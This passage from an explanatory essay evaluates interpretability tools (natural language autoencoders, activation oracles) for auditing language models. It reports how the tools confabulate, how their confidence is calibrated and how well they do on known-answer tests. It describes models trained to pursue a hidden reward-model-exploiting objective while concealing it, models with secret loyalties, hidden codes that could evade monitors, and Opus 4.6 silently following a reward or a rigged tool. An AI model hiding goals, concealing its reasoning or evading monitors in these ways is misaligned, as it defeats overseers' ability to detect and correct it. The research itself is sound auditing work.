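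The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes new descriptions, the reconstructor reconstructs the activations from them, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor continues to train on the same descriptions. By the end, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

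Since the reconstruction error doesn't reward readable writing, the text became garbled in some early runs without a warm start, even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty for drifting away from the writing that the verbalizer produced after the warm start. In simplified form:

reward = −squared distance − β × KL divergence from the warm-start verbalizer

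The KL divergence compares the two verbalizers' probabilities for each next word, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The two models could still develop a private code in which ordinary-looking English carries a hidden message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found no private code in another autoencoder either. Having an unrelated model reword the descriptions caused only 2.1 percent as much loss as swapping in a description of a different activation.

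The method takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, they:

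1. Replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description.
2. Ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other.
3. Scaled this difference, added it to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model finish the couplet.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

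The result is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is weaker evidence for a plan, because adding a direction that contains "mouse" might promote that word regardless of any existing plan. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

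### Confabulation

Verbalizers often confabulate: they present false claims as if these came from the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that one description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the verbalizer's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text that the target model had read. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a well-known chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

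They also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a claim that doesn't match anything in the activation should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were so noisy that the reconstructor was only a weak check on any single claim. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of preceding words were more likely to be true, though mistakes can recur too because neighboring activations have a lot in common.

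The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as the reconstructions improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Unsupported claims increased by at most about 11 percentage points, so most of the problem was already there after the warm start. One possible reason is that the warm start teaches the verbalizer to write specific details even if the activation doesn't contain them.

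Lek and colleagues also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This overstates the share of false claims, because a correct statement about something the model had inferred would also count as unsupported. But many claims were plainly wrong. For a sentence that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

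Even so, another language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. A verbalizer can evidently identify the text well while getting most of the details wrong.

### What the input text already gives away

If a verbalizer's description only repeats what the target model has read, an auditor could learn as much by reading the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers provide privileged information, which they define as information that people can get by examining a model's internal state but not by prompting it.

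They first looked at a standard test in which the verbalizer answers questions about something the target has read, for example which currency a country uses. They compared two verbalizers with the same language model answering from the text alone:

| Method | Receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, an untrained copy of the target | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT, a trained verbalizer | All the activations from one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
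| Ordinary language model | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The numbers are the average share of correct answers. The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that never saw an activation, so a high score on this test is not evidence of privileged information. This result doesn't prove that the verbalizer ignored the activations, which were its only access to the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from these reconstructions worked about as well as the trained verbalizer on most types of question. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

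To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people with made-up favorite foods, sports and so on, and trained one or both models on these facts. The prompts contained the people's names but not the answers. The averages below are over six types of question:

| Model that had learned the facts | Trained verbalizer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 |

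In the last row, only the verbalizer had the facts, yet it scored about as well as when the target had them too. It would have scored zero if it had reported only the target's knowledge. Guessing may account for part of the last two scores, because the verbalizer's training data had at most ten possible answers per question. Still, the pattern suggests that the verbalizer was mostly reporting its own knowledge.

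Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better on a similar test. Only the target had learned the facts, and the prompt contained only "My name is" and a name. On open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent, but its training made no measurable difference. The answers could not have come from the prompt or from facts the oracles had already learned, so verbalizers can report some of what a target has learned.

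In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found more support for verbalizers by testing what a model recognizes in a text but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The experiment can't show whether Qwen3-8B or the verbalizer drew the inferences from those clues. The verbalizer had extra training in describing texts, so it may have made some of them itself.

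### Oracles that stop reporting a secret

A verbalizer can also leave out information in the activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", in a guessing game without saying the word. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. One might expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to read that copy especially well.

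An oracle was worse at naming a model's secret word when it had been trained on a copy with the same secret. For copies of Qwen3-8B that had trained only on giving hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. An oracle trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and one trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35 percent of the time. This weakness was specific to the word. When a single model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave a low probability to "leaf" but a much higher one to "moon".

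A linear probe on the failing oracles' own activations could identify the word far more often than chance, so the word was still present inside them but didn't reach their answers. Undoing an oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than undoing it in other layers. Perhaps the oracle had learned to treat the word as background, since a trace of it was present throughout training and it was rarely the right answer. The effect may not be general. Bersia and Gaintseva tested five words in one model, and the effect was smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an autoencoder from a model with a hidden motive, its descriptions still mentioned that motive.

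An auditor can reduce the risk by training the verbalizer on the original model and then applying it to the fine-tuned copy. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 models with secret words, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models tested.

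### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's summary says that the company considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this is the wrong test. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Training rewards a text if the reconstructor can use it to recover the activation.
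2. For that, the text only has to indicate which activation it describes.
3. A text can do this while saying nothing about the activation's role in the model, or something false.
4. An accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the text explains what the activation does.

Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second half wouldn't change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim that didn't change the reconstruction. An error could even improve the score. The false claim that a passage mentioned a Korean chronicle could move the reconstruction closer to the right activation, because the chronicle's name is associated with Korean history.

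The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions. In one, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, but descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at one point in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Unlike the "mouse" edit, this one didn't contain the new answer. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

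Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words changed the model's behavior but don't think this supports reconstruction as a test, because the evidence came from changing the activation and watching what the model did. The evidence also doesn't show whether the activation holds a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers. That distinction may not matter much to an auditor, because in each case the model's choice depended on something it didn't mention. Their first point is more important, because the experiment supports the description's claim about the reward but leaves every other sentence in it untested.

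Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The test used a released autoencoder's own reconstructor to turn two descriptions back into activations, then checked which was closer to the real one. The correct description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single false claim, the correct one came closer only 60.2 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

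With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing. The test also used the verbalizer's original text as the true description, although that text probably contained false claims too. The result is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of truth, but it suggests that changing one claim often makes little difference to the reconstruction. The altered claims were all about the conversation. Claims about the model's intentions, which auditors care about most, would be harder to label as true or false.

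For these claims, researchers can at least check whether the descriptions change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The count was higher for test scenarios than for real use, and usually fell when they made the scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that only encoded how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

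Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means, and this has worked in practice. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They could confirm the fault by reading the examples, without trusting the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are easiest for ordinary behavior and are missing for hidden goals and deception, which the tool was mainly built to detect.

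### Training verbalizers to invent less

In the fall of 2026, several groups tried to reduce confabulation by changing the training. Lek and colleagues started from a weakness in the reconstruction score, which can give the verbalizer no reward for a true and useful description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it was without the description.

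In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the verbalizer's description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now identifies "right" as the answer, and the verbalizer is rewarded for using it. The next table compares autoencoders trained with the two methods. Usefulness is how often another model could answer multiple-choice questions about the text from the description.

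| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions became more reliable without becoming less useful, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward also doesn't depend on whether the text supports the claims, so a false claim that helps remove the noise still increases the reward.

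In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) introduce a two-step method called AVPO. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction. A person can also inspect the reconstruction. The researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text, score them on the main idea, the details, and the names and numbers, and train the first model to prefer high-scoring reconstructions to low-scoring ones. With a small model reading the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for the main idea and details rose from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method.

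On 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' records, the method invented a patient's name 10 percent of the time, while verbalizers trained on questions did so 87 to 99 percent of the time. The method found the right name only 3 percent of the time. Before the preference training, it invented names 6 percent of the time, so its improvement over the verbalizers seems to come from reconstructing the text first. In the test with the small model, the preference training raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from 1.5 to 37 percent. In the medical test, it lowered accuracy about patients' sex from 96 to 70 percent, no better than answering without any information.

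AVPO also loses part of the appeal of verbalizers, because its target is the text that the model read, which an auditor usually already has. A perfect reconstruction would contain no false claims, but also no privileged information.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a natural language autoencoder with an added reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, as judged by a language model. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they applied it only for the last 50 of 550 training steps. The judge can check only claims about the text, so a verbalizer could learn to avoid false claims about the text and still invent claims about the model's reasoning.

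They also found that more training on reconstruction can make an autoencoder less useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions kept improving. These details may contribute too little to the reconstruction to be kept in a short description. An auditor choosing between versions of a verbalizer should therefore compare them on tasks like the planned audit, not on variance explained.

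## Testing a tool on models whose contents are known

Nobody can check a verbalizer's description by following how the verbalizer produced it. But people trust many instruments whose workings they can't follow, because those instruments have a good record. Durán and Jongsma defend this idea under the name computational reliabilism, which they adopted from Durán and Formanek's work on computer simulations. They base trust on evidence of reliability, which avoids the regress of explaining one black box with another. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses gets them right most of the time, doctors are justified in believing its next result, even though they can't say how the system reached it.

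Durán and Jongsma accept several kinds of evidence:

- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is an artifact of the method
- a history of successes and failures in use
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma add transparency to the list of indicators. They explain in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that the list is open-ended. Different indicators support different degrees of trust.

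They had medical AI in mind, not auditing tools. If auditors could trust the target model based on its track record, they wouldn't need an interpretability tool. But they often want to know about behavior the record doesn't cover, such as what the model will do in a new situation. If they use a tool to find out, they need to know whether the tool's own track record includes cases like theirs.

### What a record covers

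In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and time but not in others. They imagine a system that learns to diagnose serious cancer in doubtful cases from a neighborhood with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system's diagnoses still reflect that risk, so it diagnoses too many serious cancers there. These mistakes are hard to notice because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumor never learns that it was harmless. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomized trials would reveal the problem. An auditor could miss a tool's mistakes in a similar way. If the tool wrongly reports a hidden goal and the developer retrains the model, the model's good behavior afterward will seem to show that retraining removed the goal.

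Shen argues that people need to be able to run a model freely but don't need to understand it, and describes a related limit. Testers can estimate a system's performance with error bars only when they can sample the situations they care about. Otherwise, they have to infer it from substitutes. Auditors looking for hidden goals have to use substitutes because nobody has a collection of models that developed such goals on their own and whose goals are confirmed.

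Researchers train models to have a hidden behavior, then test whether a tool can find it. These tests provide the kind of track record that reliabilism requires, but only for models trained this way.

### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoder on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. This version tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it recognizes the high score as a mistake. Reward models are separate models that often take the place of people in scoring a language model's answers during training.

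The model had acquired this objective in two stages. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the published version of this test. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use the autoencoder, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to do more than find an odd behavior such as the chocolate; its final report had to establish that the target knew its odd behaviors exploited documented errors in reward models.

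Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them. Because they adjusted the instructions to fit those 22 reports, the agreement doesn't show how accurate Opus was on others. They had also extended an older set of instructions to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The extension was reasonable because the old version undervalued such evidence, but it favored agents with interpretability tools.

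Anthropic's summary gives the success rates for agents without training data. The other two rows describe the pattern that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

| Training data the agent could search | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| All of it | Less successful than with pretraining data only | More successful |
| Pretraining data only | Search alone did well | No benefit |

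The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the Oxford documents and failed with one trained on other data. The successful SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

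Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data because they tended to assume that the misbehavior came from later training and searched there first. When they had only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An auditor who has the right documents may need only a text search, so the autoencoder is more useful when those documents are missing or nobody knows where to look.

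The autoencoder's training data didn't mention the Oxford study, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target and may have inherited information about the study. As with the invented people in the previous section, the descriptions could have come from that information instead of the activation. One result suggests that the activations mattered. Autoencoders trained at a later layer still produced descriptions that mentioned specific biases, but not reward models.

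That result also shows a weakness in the test. The researchers used a layer where earlier work on the same model had located the concept of reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such guide and might choose a layer where the tool finds nothing.

If each agent succeeds 13 percent of the time, an auditor can improve the odds by running many agents. If their results were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 75 percent of the time. The auditor would then have to recognize the right report among the ten. The published rates don't show how hard that would be. They come from a model that did have a hidden objective, so they don't measure how often agents would report one that wasn't there.

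### Records that do not carry over

The difficulty of an audit depends on how the builders hid the behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models with 14 types of hidden behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't confess when asked directly. Those that learned their behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. The Haiku model learned about its biases from documents, so it may be an easier target than a model that acquired a goal another way. The most effective tools in AuditBench used other language models to write varied prompts for the target, which doesn't require access to activations.

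*Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a tool's success on models whose contents are known may not carry over to ordinary behavior. It reports that tools for reading activations clearly helped in tests on models with narrow extra training. The same kinds of tools were then used to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's ordinary behavior. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool.

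The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. When changing the prompt affected the behavior, the autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. A tool can evidently be good at finding an unusual fact stored in a model but little help in explaining why the model did something.

Bazzani and Mossing introduced tests that establish a known answer about an ordinary model's behavior without giving the model a secret. In one, Qwen3-8B receives 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square from that question and ask it again. If the answer changes, the square influenced the original answer. A language model then reads a description of the activation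 at the last square and judges whether the square influenced the answer.

Longer training hurts an autoencoder on some of their tests but not on others. The table shows the pattern over 500 steps, averaged over 12 runs:

| What the description should reveal | Scores after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word, or a concept inserted into the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
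| Whether a hint caused an error, or a blogger's age | Stayed about level |
| The period of a book, or a method behind a mathematical answer | Fell |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the scores for hints may have stayed level because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. For secret words, the verbalizer may need more training.

A tool's test results apply only to the version tested and the type of question used. Good results on secret words, for example, don't show that an autoencoder can explain errors. Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing on a wide range of tasks, especially ones that resemble audits. One of their own tasks tests whether descriptions reveal that a model knows it made up a fact after a software tool failed, which is close to the deception that auditors worry about. But the results varied so much between training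 runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this task to compare autoencoders.

### Can an oracle's confidence be trusted?

A tool that is often wrong can still be useful if it indicates which answers are probably right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether activation oracles do this, using the secret-word game from the previous section. They used 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle, giving 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracle received only the target's activations, not its text.

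They compared five ways to measure confidence:

- Ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100.
- Compare the probabilities it gives to five labels, from "very low" to "very high".
- Use the probability it gave to the words of its answer.
- Sample twenty answers and use the share that agree with the most common one.
- Give each of the 20 possible words a score, based on how probable the oracle finds it as an answer.

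If a confidence score is well calibrated, answers given with 80 percent confidence, for example, are right 80 percent of the time. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten ranges of confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more answers. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" as its confidence almost every time but was right only 21.7 percent of the time, so its calibration error was 78.3 percentage points.

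An oracle can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, one that gave every answer 22 percent confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on this task. The researchers therefore also report the AUC, which here is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct when scoring 20 words | AUC, stated number | AUC, agreement of twenty answers | AUC, scoring 20 words |
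|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging whether its answers were right, and for Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. Agreement scores were a much better guide. In one example with the secret word "blue", the stated confidence was 100 percent for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement scores were 75 and 10 percent respectively.

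Scoring the 20 words was the most accurate method for every oracle. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were either blank or generic words such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues limited the oracles to those 20 words, they found the right word in a third to a half of these cases, so the oracles had extracted more from the activations than their written answers showed.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing and suggest ranking the answers by agreement or probability and checking the most confident ones by hand. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the agreement method, but those words came from the same game. Accuracy also differed by a factor of about ten between words, so a score calibrated on average may be badly wrong for a particular secret.

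The choice of layer mattered here too. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6 percent of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. The researchers could pick the better layer because they knew the answers.

Every target in this study had a secret word. If an auditor scored the same 20 words on a model without a secret, the method would still pick one, because the 20 probabilities always add up to 100 percent. The study shows how well oracles identify a secret that exists, but not how well they detect whether there is one.

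### How base rates change the meaning of an alarm

Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 90 percent of conversations in which a model deceives the user, and for 5 percent of those in which it doesn't. An auditor who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that involve deception:

share of alarms that are right = 0.9 × base rate / (0.9 × base rate + 0.05 × (1 − base rate))

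The next table applies this formula to 10,000 conversations.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

In a known-answer test where half the conversations involve deception, 95 percent of the tool's alarms are correct. If deception occurs in 1 percent of real conversations, about five out of six alarms are false, even if the tool detects deception equally well in both settings. A confidence score calibrated on the test would therefore be far too high in real use.

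An alarm raises the probability of deception from 1 to 15 percent, which may justify a closer look. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. An auditor can use the tool to choose which conversations to investigate, but an alarm does not prove that a model lied.

The false-alarm rate matters most when the behavior is rare, so testers need many cases known to be clean. If a tool raises no false alarms in 50 clean cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still nearly 6 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean cases without a false alarm.

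Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description suggested that belief. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which turned out to be about designing tests. They treat this 4 percent rate as a rough noise level, although a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

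Under their rule, the result also depends on how many descriptions they read. If each description had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, reading 50 would falsely flag 5 percent of transcripts, and reading 1,000 would flag 63 percent. Reading only a few can miss real cases. In one test scenario, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the autoencoder flagged, apparently because the 50 positions often missed that passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare situations and don't interpret a rate of 20 percent as a 20 percent belief.

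### When agreement between tools counts

A second tool can make an alarm much more convincing. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and deception again occurs in 1 percent of 10,000 conversations. If the tools make their mistakes independently, both will flag 81 of the 100 deceptive conversations and only about 25 of the 9,900 others. When both flag a conversation, they are right 77 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for one tool alone.

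The improvement depends on the tools making different mistakes, so a second tool that always gives the same result as the first adds nothing. If the second tool repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both tools will flag about 248 of the same honest conversations, and only 25 percent of their joint alarms will be right.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out when agreement between explanation methods should count as evidence. The methods must be meant to explain the same thing and have different sources of error. They should give the same explanation for the same model, but usually different explanations for models that work differently. Each method should also give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Some methods that highlight parts of an image fail this last requirement, because they produce almost the same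 picture for a trained network and a random one. Agreement between two such methods may only reflect the outlines in the image.

Two verbalizers can share flaws. If both started as copies of the target and were trained on the same summaries, they may fill gaps with the same plausible guess. Rewording a question to one oracle provides even less independent evidence than comparing two verbalizers. Equally accurate additive models can also agree on a false pattern when trained on the same badly recorded data.

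Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the autoencoder's descriptions. This is mildly reassuring because the two methods work very differently. But both use the same activations, and a description is often more specific than any feature. If a description mentions a Korean chronicle, a feature that responds to Korean history supports the general subject, but the chronicle may still be invented.

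A claim is stronger when a different method also supports it. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers then traced how internal features affected the answer, and the results supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

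The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and not planned to deceive anyone. The traced features don't test that conclusion, so the agreement about the arithmetic shouldn't make an auditor more confident about the model's intentions.

Known-answer tests can show how often two tools make the same mistakes. With the error rates above, independent tools should both raise a false alarm in about 25 of 10,000 honest conversations. If testers find 250, the tools share a flaw, and the auditor should use the measured number when calculating what a joint alarm means. Schuster and Boge leave open how strongly agreement predicts a correct explanation, and propose settling this with cases where researchers know the right answer. Such tests would still miss any flaw that the tools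 share only on models unlike those tested.
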